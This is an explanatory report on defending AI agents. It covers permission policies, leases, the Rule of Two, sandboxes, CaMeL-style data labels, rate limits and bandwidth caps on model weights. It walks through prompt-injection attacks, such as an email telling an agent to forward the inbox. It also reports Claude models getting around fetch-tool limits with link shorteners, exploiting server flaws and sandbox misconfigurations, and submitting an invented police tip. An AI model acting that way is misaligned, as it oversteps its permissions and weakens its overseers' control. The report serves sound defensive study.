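2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting on Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the posting rule to that recipient, and the change takes effect automatically.
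4. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt. If the attack also fools the model that drafts the rules, its proposal to allow sending would need approval.

An SMT solver, not the language model, determines which changes need approval. The solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It looks for any request that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the agent's permissions have not grown.

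On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of policy changes in the AgentDojo tests required approval. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the share of successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%.

The solver can determine that a change adds permissions, but not whether the user would want them. In the example, the legitimate request to post on Slack and the malicious one to forward the inbox both arrive by email. Someone has to tell them apart, and an operator who sets Progent to automatically approve every expansion loses the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the rules cover only tool requests, so they don't stop an attack that makes the agent give its user a false answer. It also warns that planted text could cause policy updates to relax the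 rules, a problem that the approval step in Progent's May 2026 version addresses.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges permissions in a hierarchy in which some include others, as permission to manage a calendar includes permission to read it. It assigns the permissions weights and calculates which set covers the task with the lowest total weight. The user then approves that set. MiniScope adds only 1% to 6% to the running time. When two sets would both cover the task, however, the weights determine which one the user sees, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-weight set is unique.

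### Leases for a single action

A permission that was right for one step can stay in place after the step is over. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes this problem from incorrect authorization, since a system can authorize every action correctly and still leave the agent with permissions it has finished using. Granting each permission as a lease solves this because the lease expires automatically.

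*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents a lease system called IntentCap. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the result as an issue in a named repository. One PDF contains hidden instructions to file the issue in an attacker's repository instead. A rule that allows the agent to create issues would not stop this, because the user asked it to create one.

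IntentCap restricts where each part of the request may come from. The repository's name must come from the user, the procedure from the agent's written workflow, and the format of the request from the tool's description. The PDF may supply only data for the tables and the text of the issue. A language model assembles a lease for creating one issue, and a fixed program checks that the repository's name appears in the user's request, so the attacker's repository is rejected. The lease ends once the agent has created the issue.

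In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks of correct behavior. A version that treated all sources as equally trustworthy accepted 94% of the events it should have denied, so most of the protection comes from tracking where information originated. But these were recorded events, and IntentCap has not yet been tested against attackers who adapt by trying to get their text labeled as the user's.

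Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide risky tools from an agent until there is trusted evidence that it may use them. An agent summarizing an email, for example, would not see the tools for sending or deleting one. In their tests, planted instructions could not trigger the hidden tools, but the defense collapsed when the researchers let planted text forge the evidence of authorization.

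### Putting a price on permissions

An organization can also ration permissions by risk. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that the intelligence agencies do this with tokens. One token would represent the risk of giving an average employee with Secret clearance an electronic copy of one document for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, which would encourage people to choose safer kinds, and each person's supply could be renewed annually.

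Later researchers designed markets in risk tokens and schemes in which users paid for access from a periodic budget. In one such budget scheme, the designers worried that budgeting would burden people, and that users would spend whatever was left before the period ended. They also found it hard to put a cost on every task.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa argued that pricing suits agents better, since software can compare prices at every step without tiring of it. In their proposal, *elastic least privilege*, an agent starts with a few free permissions. It can lease others within limits set by its owner, paying by the minute from a budget that refills. The suggested base price is 1 unit a minute for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The total is then multiplied by

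**s = 1/(1 − φ)**

Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent's session already includes. The combination comes from Meta's Rule of Two, under which an agent should not have untrusted input, private data and an outside channel at the same time.

- With one of the three, φ = 1/3 and s = 1/(2/3) = 1.5.
- With two, φ = 2/3 and s = 1/(1/3) = 3.
- With all three, φ = 1 and the formula would divide by zero. The system refuses the request, whatever the agent has left to spend.

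Suppose an agent has to repair the code of a public project and reads public bug reports, which count as untrusted input. The charge for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change the code adds an outside channel, which raises the multiplier to 3 for both permissions, so the total charge is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Leasing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240 units. In the paper's example, the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then leases write access for another six and gives both permissions back. This uses 93 units, including a surcharge for repeated requests.

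In a second example, an agent under an attacker's control requests access to one private repository after another. It gets access to eight, for between 11 and 18 minutes each, before its budget runs out. The fixed refusal stops it from publishing anything, because that would complete the forbidden combination. This refusal is therefore the most important protection, and the paper acknowledges that the multiplier adds no guarantee of its own. The budget limits how long an agent can hold extra permissions, but an agent can copy a secret in seconds.

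Elastic least privilege is untested. The prices are illustrative, and the examples come from a short simulation.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested one part of this approach in their October rerun of the 544 scenarios. They labelled each tool with how powerful it was and a cost from 1 to 10, but nothing enforced the costs. On the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the labels halved the rate at which the agent chose a powerful tool too early, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels giving irrelevant information, such as a tool's response time, did not reduce that rate on any model. However, the agent mostly tried more of the ordinary tools and then turned to a powerful one. It used a powerful tool at some point in 73.0% of scenarios, compared with 77.2% without labels.

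Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, and to retry it after an error, worked much better. The share of tasks that this model completed without any over-powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. So instructions have some effect, but in nearly half the tasks the model still used an over-powerful tool or didn't finish, and the study doesn't test the effect of adding a budget.

### When the system asks the user

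None of these methods can settle every request, and the usual fallback is to ask the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs, but that wouldn't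 obviously explain the decline.

Users also avoid prompts by writing standing rules that let some commands run without one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a second model review actions in place of the user. Actions that auto mode classes as low-risk, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without review. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest standing rules. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return, so the agent can't argue for an action and planted text can't directly reach the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the system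 goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most of its Claude apps.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on harder cases, 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

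Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and it says auto mode should not replace careful human review of critical systems. Auto mode also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. In one incident inside the company, the agent had to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch, but an agent without permission to assign that role could not have made the mistake.

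Asking less often may make people's answers more useful. Progent asks the approver only about changes that expand permissions. The elastic proposal would combine requests. In its simulated attack, the owner would see one alarming request for 22 private repositories instead of 22 routine-looking ones. Nobody has tested combined requests on users, but one comparison from Anthropic is encouraging. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of single actions.

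## Keeping untrusted input, private data and outside channels apart

An agent can leak data when it holds a combination of permissions that are harmless separately. The GitHub attack that Invariant Labs reported combined three ordinary abilities of a coding agent: reading public text, reading private files and publishing. Some tasks need all three, so an agent with only the permissions its task requires can still leak data. Some designers therefore also limit which permissions an agent can combine.

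### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and any means of outside communication that could carry the data away. Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", points out that a single tool can supply more than one of these. An email account holds private messages and can receive mail from anyone who knows the address, so an agent that can both read and send email has all three.

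Outside channels are hard to close because almost any web request can carry data, even one that only loads an image. Willison lists 14 cases of flaws that could leak data from commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, and writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, mostly by blocking the channel. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. When people connect an agent to tools from several suppliers, no vendor is checking the combined system, so he advises them never to combine untrusted input, private data and an outside channel.

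Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule is broader than the trifecta, which concerns stolen data, because it also covers attacks such as a planted instruction to delete a database.

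Meta's example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that manages an inbox. A spam email contains instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack, but the user loses something different in each case.

| Property removed | How Email-Bot then works | What a planted instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads email only from trusted senders | Nothing, unless it arrives in a trusted sender's email |
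| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Affect test data |
| Outside channel | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft | Distort a summary, or get a bad draft past the user |

Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Claude Code's users rarely refused a prompt, so this is a serious weakness in any design that relies on approval for the third property.

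### Why the session has to remember

Checking each action separately cannot enforce such a rule. When an agent posts a comment on a public project, the request looks like any other comment. The danger arises because the agent read a stranger's text and a private file some minutes earlier, and both are still in the model's context.

The system therefore has to keep a record of what has entered the session. Suppose an agent posts a question on a public forum, reads the replies and then opens a company file. The record goes from empty to "untrusted" and then to "untrusted and private". From that point the system refuses anything that would send data out. It would do the same if the agent had opened the file before reading the replies. Meta allows a one-way switch of this kind, in which an agent browses the internet first and loses its outside connection when it starts using internal systems.

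Starting a new session clears the record, but the agent also forgets its work, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. The new session is clean only if nothing carries over, and many agents keep notes between sessions. Fokou (2026) warns in *PARALLAX* that planted instructions can persist in such memory. A record that ends with the session would miss them, so the notes themselves need to be labeled with their source.

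### Rules a model is told and rules it cannot break

If the rule is written only in the agent's instructions, planted text can contradict it. Fokou compares relying on the instructions to asking computer users to follow a security policy that the operating system doesn't enforce, which helps against accidents but not against a determined attacker. Training has a similar limit. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a model decides correctly 99% of the time, attackers can look for inputs in the other 1%.

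Restrictions can also fail with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the form belonged to a police department and that the model filled it in with an invented tip. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It doesn't say how many runs it reviewed, so the report doesn't show how often such actions happen.

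Different things were supposed to hold the model back in these cases. A public tip form accepts what people type into it, so little besides the model's own judgment could keep it from submitting a false tip during a test. The paid data had a restriction that the model could get around, and the fetch tool enforced a limit that had a gap. Rijo reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. A model without a connection can't submit a form on a real website, however it interprets its instructions.

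The Rule of Two might not have prevented the police tip. An agent that browses the open web and holds no private data has only two of the three properties, and Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

### Isolating programs from what they must not reach

An environment can enforce a limit by putting things out of reach. One long-established way to do this is *privilege separation*, which divides a program into processes with different permissions. Despite the similar name, it differs from Saltzer and Schroeder's *separation of privilege*, which requires two parties to authorize an action.

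OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, is the standard example. It has to communicate with strangers over a network and perform operations that need high privileges, so its developers split it into two processes. One handles the connection and has very few permissions. The other, a small monitor, keeps the privileges and performs specific operations at the first process's request. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the exposed process can crash it or send requests to the monitor, but does not get the monitor's privileges. Fokou proposes the same split for AI agents, with the model in a process that can only propose actions and a separate process that checks and performs them.

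Coding agents more often run in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that blocks access to files and network addresses outside a permitted set. Such an agent has to read code and documentation from strangers, so the sandbox restricts the other two parts of the trifecta. File limits keep the agent away from private data, and network limits close the outside channel. Both are needed, because without network limits the agent can still send out whatever it is allowed to read, such as the project's own code, and it can damage files unrelated to the project if only its network access is limited.

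The security company Sophos describes two ways to restrict an agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run each session's tool calls in a container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the computer. The container is optional, so it protects only users who turn it on, and according to the project's own documentation, "this is not a perfect security boundary". A tool called nono has the operating system's kernel enforce a list of what the agent may use from the moment it starts, and the model can't override that list. Nono also keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's memory. It suits a developer's own machine better than an agent that runs remotely for long periods.

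Agents that use a web browser are harder to restrict because they work by clicking and typing. A click might open a menu or transfer money, so a rule about clicks makes little sense. ceLLMate, one of the systems that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to websites. Requests have a clearer meaning than clicks, but ceLLMate needs the websites' developers to supply information about them.

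### Following each piece of data

Untrusted input, private data and outside channels can't be kept apart when a task needs all three. An agent that answers customers' emails, for example, has to read the emails, look up the customers' records and send replies. Tracking what kinds of data a session has read doesn't help much either, because the whole session counts as untrusted after the first email and as private after the first customer record.

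*Information-flow control* tracks individual pieces of data instead. Each value carries a label showing whether it is untrusted (U), secret (S), both or neither. When a program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both:

**label(x combined with y) = label(x) ∪ label(y)**

A customer's balance might be labeled {S} and a line from a web page {U}, so a sentence containing both would be labeled {U, S}. The system checks these labels before any sensitive action. For example, a payment tool might reject an account number marked U, and an email tool might block anything marked S from being sent outside the company. IntentCap, the lease system that checks whether a repository's name came from the user, uses a similar idea.

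CaMeL, published in 2025, is a leading use of this method for AI agents. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL uses labels and divides the work between two models. Suppose a user writes, "Find the new meeting room in Dana's last email and send it to Omar."

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches Dana's last email, extracts the room, looks up Omar in the user's contacts and sends him the room.
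2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text untrusted and secret.
3. Finding the room in free text takes a language model, so the interpreter passes the email to a second one, which has no tools. It can only return a value, and that value keeps the email's labels.
4. Before calling the email tool, the interpreter checks where each input came from. Omar's address came from the user's contacts, so it passes. The tool's policy must also allow Omar to receive something taken from a private email.
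5. If every check passes, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise it refuses the call.

If Dana's email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, the planning model never sees it, so the program it writes has no forwarding step. The second model sees the instruction but cannot send anything. Rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker here, though it might get past a filter.

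The labels are meant to stop attacks that work without changing the plan. If the user had asked the agent to send the room to "the address Dana gives", someone who tampered with the email could have put in a different address. The program would stay the same, but the label would show that the address came from an untrusted source, so the interpreter would not use it.

Labels must also cover information that a program reveals without copying it. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above a certain figure, the email reveals something about the balance, whatever the message contains. In such cases, CaMeL treats the sending itself as secret and blocks it.

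Because CaMeL plans in advance, its planning model must write code for tool results it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, had to add descriptions of these formats to every tool in two benchmarks before the agents performed reasonably well. The paper treats adding them as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

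### What the label checks cost

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on the banking part of AgentDojo, the set of prompt injection tests on which Progent also did well. The banking part has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacks for each. They ran everything up to three times with two recent models and compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori. The table counts only the attacked runs that finished.

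| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, label checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, label checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, label checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

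Most of the protection came from planning before reading. With the label checks off, the division between the two models still stopped all but five of 622 attacks. Turning the checks on stopped those five as well but cut the share of completed tasks by nearly half. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the drop in completed tasks is large and appears with both models.

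The attacks may have been easier to stop than real ones. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never include, such as a payment during a task that only summarizes transactions, so only the other 47 really test the labels. AgentDojo is also older than CaMeL, so its attacks were not aimed at this design, and an attacker who could guess the plan might do better.

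Other systems from 2026 show the same trade-off. *SPA* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that keep working across a series of requests. On AgentDojo, where each task is a single request, its label checks reduced successful attacks from four to none in 949 runs, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of attempts before they ran, typically because the plan used a tool's untrusted output in a more sensitive action. TypeGuard, which Garby and colleagues discuss, completed 15 of 21 tasks on AgentDojo's workplace chat tests with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

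Stricter checks prevent agents from completing some tasks because people often want an agent to act on outside information. For example, "Find my friend's payment details on their website and send them $50" requires passing untrusted data to a payment tool. The check correctly labels the data as untrusted and correctly refuses the payment, but the user's task is left undone.

Randori keeps its checks on and avoids much of this loss through *endorsement*, which lets the planning model approve a particular piece of untrusted data for use in a particular action. The model does this while writing the program, before it has read anything from outside, so a planted instruction can't influence the decision. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 64.6% to 54.2% on MiMo-v2.5 and from 75.0% to 62.5% on another model, Qwen3.7-plus. Randori also runs each program in a simulated world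 first and corrects its errors there, so error messages containing untrusted text do not reach the planning model.

Endorsement reopens a small part of the risk. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user told the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With endorsement off, the checks blocked this attack, but they also blocked payments based on an unaltered file. An approval step might suit such cases better, since a wrong payment can be expensive and nobody can take back a leaked secret.

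CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) measured CaMeL at an average of 81.7 seconds per task on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, compared with 6.3 seconds for an agent with no defense. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds, because it approves calls without consulting a model if they match a prepared plan and sends only the others for review. *AttriGuard* (2026) recorded 105 seconds for CaMeL on Llama 3.3 70B and 165 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32 to 41 for its own method. Both papers promote a competing defense, but both found that CaMeL's delay is large. The delay matters less for a task that runs overnight than for one where the user is waiting.

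### What still gets through

False content can corrupt an answer without causing any forbidden action, because labels record where text came from, not whether it is true. If an attacker changes the room in Dana's email, CaMeL sends Omar the wrong room and every check passes. Likewise, the hidden line in David C's CV example could work on a model with no tools. In one AgentDojo case, an attack on CaMeL counted as successful because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word in its answer. Garby and colleagues found that four independently built systems were left with much the same few cases, and they take this as a limit of the method.

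Data can also leave through a permitted destination. Claude's chat app can access private memories of earlier conversations and read web pages, so Anthropic lets its fetching tool open only addresses that the user typed or that came from the companion search tool. In July, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in this design and got Claude to leak private information. A list of approved addresses limits where a request can go, but not what it reveals or who can read it at the other end.

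*Side channels* carry information through a program's behavior, such as whether it finishes, instead of its output. Garby and colleagues found two gaps of this general kind in CaMeL. The first was that a step the program skipped could reveal information. The second was that the loop that retries failed programs runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so small leaks could add up. Randori runs on an interpreter for which they produced a computer-checked proof that secret inputs can't affect public results, except through flows that the program explicitly permits. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a run finishes.

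Finally, a sandbox protects only what its operators have configured it to protect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from recent tests on unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's sandbox tools, the search found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic has added a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

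## Limits on how often an actor may act

Sandboxes and data labels limit which actions an actor can take, but not how often. A million emails to strangers are spam, even though one is harmless. A *rate limit* is a maximum number of actions in a given period. Nobody has to judge whether a particular action is good or bad to apply it, so it can help against misuse that looks like ordinary work.

### The token bucket

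The simplest rate limit allows a set number of actions per fixed period, such as 120 an hour, and resets the count when each period ends. An actor can therefore take 120 actions just before two o'clock and another 120 just after, making 240 within a few minutes without exceeding the limit in either hour.

Many systems use a *token bucket* instead. The tokens here are only a count and have nothing to do with bearer tokens. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r of them per minute until it is full. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the system refuses further actions or makes them wait. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most b tokens, and in t minutes it gains at most rt more. An actor can't use more tokens than that, so

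**actions in t minutes ≤ b + rt**

With b = 20 and r = 2, an actor can take at most 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 actions in an hour. It can take the first 20 all at once, but then it is limited to two a minute. After ten idle minutes, the bucket is full again. The capacity b accounts for 20 of the 22 actions allowed in a single minute but only 20 of the 2,900 allowed in a day, so it mainly sets the size of a burst, while r sets the long-run pace.

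In estimates of worst-case loss, b + rt replaces actions per hour multiplied by hours until noticed. The b is easy to forget, but a bucket that holds 2,000 tokens and gains 2,000 a day allows 4,000 actions in the first day, twice the daily rate. A *rolling limit* prevents this by continuously counting the actions in the past 24 hours, so no 24-hour stretch can exceed 2,000. However, the system has to record when recent actions happened, whereas a token bucket needs only the current count and the time of the last update.

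### Sender, target or whole system

Every rate limit has to specify which actions are counted together. A website can count requests from each network address, wrong passwords for each account, or all requests to the site.

| Limit attached to | Example | What it bounds | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender | 100 requests an hour from each address | What one address can do | The same requests spread over many addresses |
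| The target | Ten wrong PINs for each account | The risk to one account | A few tries at each of many accounts |
| The whole system | 10,000 orders an hour across a shop | The total | One actor using up everyone's allowance |

Limits on senders, whether accounts or addresses, work badly when one party can act through many of them. In *Captchas on Cloudflare-Proxied Sites*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Kern (2025) describes bots that fill shopping carts at small online stores, possibly to see whether a discount appears. Filling a cart is one of the more demanding requests such a site handles, and hundreds of junk carts can overload it. Operators used to treat a block of 256 neighboring addresses as one sender. According to Kern, this no longer works because the bots use addresses from all over a large cloud provider's network, often in different regions.

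Limiting all visitors together would protect the server, but Kern warns that it can lock out real customers. Making people log in before they fill a cart would help, but store owners object because they want to let customers buy as guests. Everyone in an office may also share one IP address, so a per-address limit meant for a single bot can block them all.

A limit on the target avoids these problems because it applies no matter who is acting. There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. If an account allows ten different guesses at a random PIN before it locks, the chance that one of them is right is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Guessing from a thousand computers does not improve those odds, since every wrong guess counts toward the same account's limit.

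The bound applies to one account, however. If a bank has 100,000 accounts with the same limit and someone uses up the guesses on all of them, each customer's risk is still only 0.1%, but the bank can expect to have 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 accounts to repair. The true figure would probably be higher because people often choose birthdays and simple patterns instead of random PINs.

The protection a limit gives also depends on whether the allowance renews. If an attacker gets only ten guesses until the owner resets the PIN, the total stays at ten, but ten guesses a day adds up to 3,650 in a year, which gives a 36.5% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN that nobody changes.

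The bank could also limit wrong PINs across all accounts. If it allowed only 1,000 an hour, random guessing would succeed about once every ten hours. But honest customers would also reach that limit if 1% of them mistyped their PINs in the same hour, and the bank would then have to turn honest people away. A system-wide limit probably works better here as an alarm than as a hard stop.

### Slowing computer worms

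A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines in half an hour, much faster than people could respond. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* had proposed a limit that takes effect automatically the year before.

An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, therefore limited only connections to new machines. A connection to a recently contacted machine goes through immediately, while one to a new machine may have to wait in a queue.

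Suppose the throttle lets through one new connection a second. Someone opening an unfamiliar website would barely notice the wait. A worm trying 200 new machines a second would have 199 connections waiting after the first second, and a backlog that large is a sign of infection.

Twycross and Williamson's *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle* (2003) reported tests of a working version. The throttle took less than a second to stop a real worm, Nimda-D, from spreading, and it also stopped several configurations of a worm built for testing. Most antivirus software of the time looked for the code of known viruses, but the throttle looks only at how a machine behaves on the network, so it can act against a worm that nobody has analyzed. Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* applied the same idea to viruses that spread by email, which also send messages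 faster than people do and to more varied addresses.

The throttle limits a worm's spread from an infected machine but does not prevent the infection, so whoever installs it mostly protects other people. Machines without it go on spreading the worm at full speed. Individual owners may therefore be hard to persuade to install it, though an organization that runs all the machines on a network gets the benefit itself. A worm could stay under the limit by making new connections no faster than a person does, but it would then spread more slowly and leave people more time to respond.

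### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

False rumors on the messaging app WhatsApp spread in a similar way, except that people do the copying. WhatsApp used to let users forward a message to 20 people or groups at once, and later reduced the limit to five. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect in a simulation.

Researchers joined public political WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around each country's election and tracked 784,000 different images. They used this data to build a network for each country, connecting any two groups that had a member in common. They then simulated how a message spreads, starting with one random user who shares it. Everyone in the groups that receive the message has some chance of sharing it too, and a forwarding limit sets how many groups each person can send it to.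 The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256. The limit of 256 applied to WhatsApp's separate broadcast feature.

Lower limits slowed the spread about tenfold, however catchy the message was. Melo and colleagues conclude that a limit of five can slow it up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256. But the limits didn't stop messages from spreading, and a sufficiently viral one still reached the whole network quickly. When the researchers used the timing of real posts instead of the simulation's abstract rounds, a message in India reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, even with a limit of five.

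A limit on forwarding can slow a message without stopping it. Suppose each person who shares a message forwards it to k groups, each group has 100 other members, and 1% of them pass it on. Each sharer then produces k × 100 × 0.01 = k new sharers, if no one belongs to two of the groups. With k = 20, the number of new sharers passes 100,000 in about four rounds, and with k = 5 it takes about seven or eight. The number stops growing only if each sharer produces at most one more, which in this example means k = 1.

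In April 2020 WhatsApp began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Later that month the company said that forwarding of such messages had fallen by 70%. WhatsApp can't read the encrypted messages, so the figure doesn't show how many of the missing forwards were false rumors and how many were jokes or useful warnings.

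The real limits are also looser than the simulated one, which caps the total number of groups each person can reach. They restrict only how many chats a user can choose at once, so a user who wants to reach more can forward the message again. Actual delays may therefore be shorter than the study suggests, at least when people are determined to spread something. On the other hand, the study covers only public groups, and most WhatsApp conversations are private.

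*Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) cites the simulation as evidence that forwarding limits are ineffective. This seems too harsh, because a tenfold delay is valuable if someone uses the extra time. Melo and colleagues found a point in the simulation when many people had seen the message but not yet shared it, and they suggest that WhatsApp could disable forwarding for that message then. WhatsApp would need a way to identify the message, which is difficult in an encrypted app.

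### Bandwidth limits on AI model weights

A rate limit can also protect something large by making it slow to steal. An AI model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter safeguards for its more capable models, Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on how much data can leave the computing environments that hold its models' weights.

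If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, copying all of them out would take 200 days. These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic's account of the control gives no figure for the limit. The company hopes eventually to make the limit low enough that a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before anyone noticed, even after breaking through much of its other security.

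*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of this approach. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The bound holds whether the thief is an outside intruder, a dishonest employee or a misbehaving AI model, as long as all outgoing data is subject to the limit.

The 200-day copying time helps only if someone is watching for theft. Anthropic's security systems can block traffic when unusual use of bandwidth suggests a theft, and the company says that introducing the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. A thief might also compress the weights, and reducing them to a quarter of their size would cut the copying time to 50 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that weights are generally harder to compress than text, but that researchers are looking for more compressible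 forms.

Honest users need bandwidth too, because a model's answers leave through the same connection. At 4 kilobytes per answer, 10 gigabytes a day would allow 2.5 million answers. A popular service would need more, but raising the limit would also let a thief take more data each day.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers so that the same number fit under a tighter limit. Language models are good at this because they can predict much of a text, so the sender transmits only what they predict wrongly. A model with add-ons trained on particular subjects compressed chat conversations to 9% of their original size, versus 18% without them.

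The paper also tests a much tighter limit. A small model outside the protected area attempts a problem, asks a large model inside the area ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises its answer, so only ten bits leave the area. The test used two of Anthropic's models, Haiku as the smaller and Opus as the larger, on problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved. With Opus answering its questions, Haiku solved 37.9% of the programming problems and 7.9% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 36.4% and 6.5%. The ten bits from Opus therefore added little, and a service that relied on them would lose most of the larger model's benefit.

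In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that bandwidth limits make theft of its "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also says that its protections at this level are not designed to stop nation-state attackers with advanced methods or insiders with continuing access to the weights. The August report still lists the limits among ten notable controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them, so outsiders can't judge how tight the bandwidth limits are.

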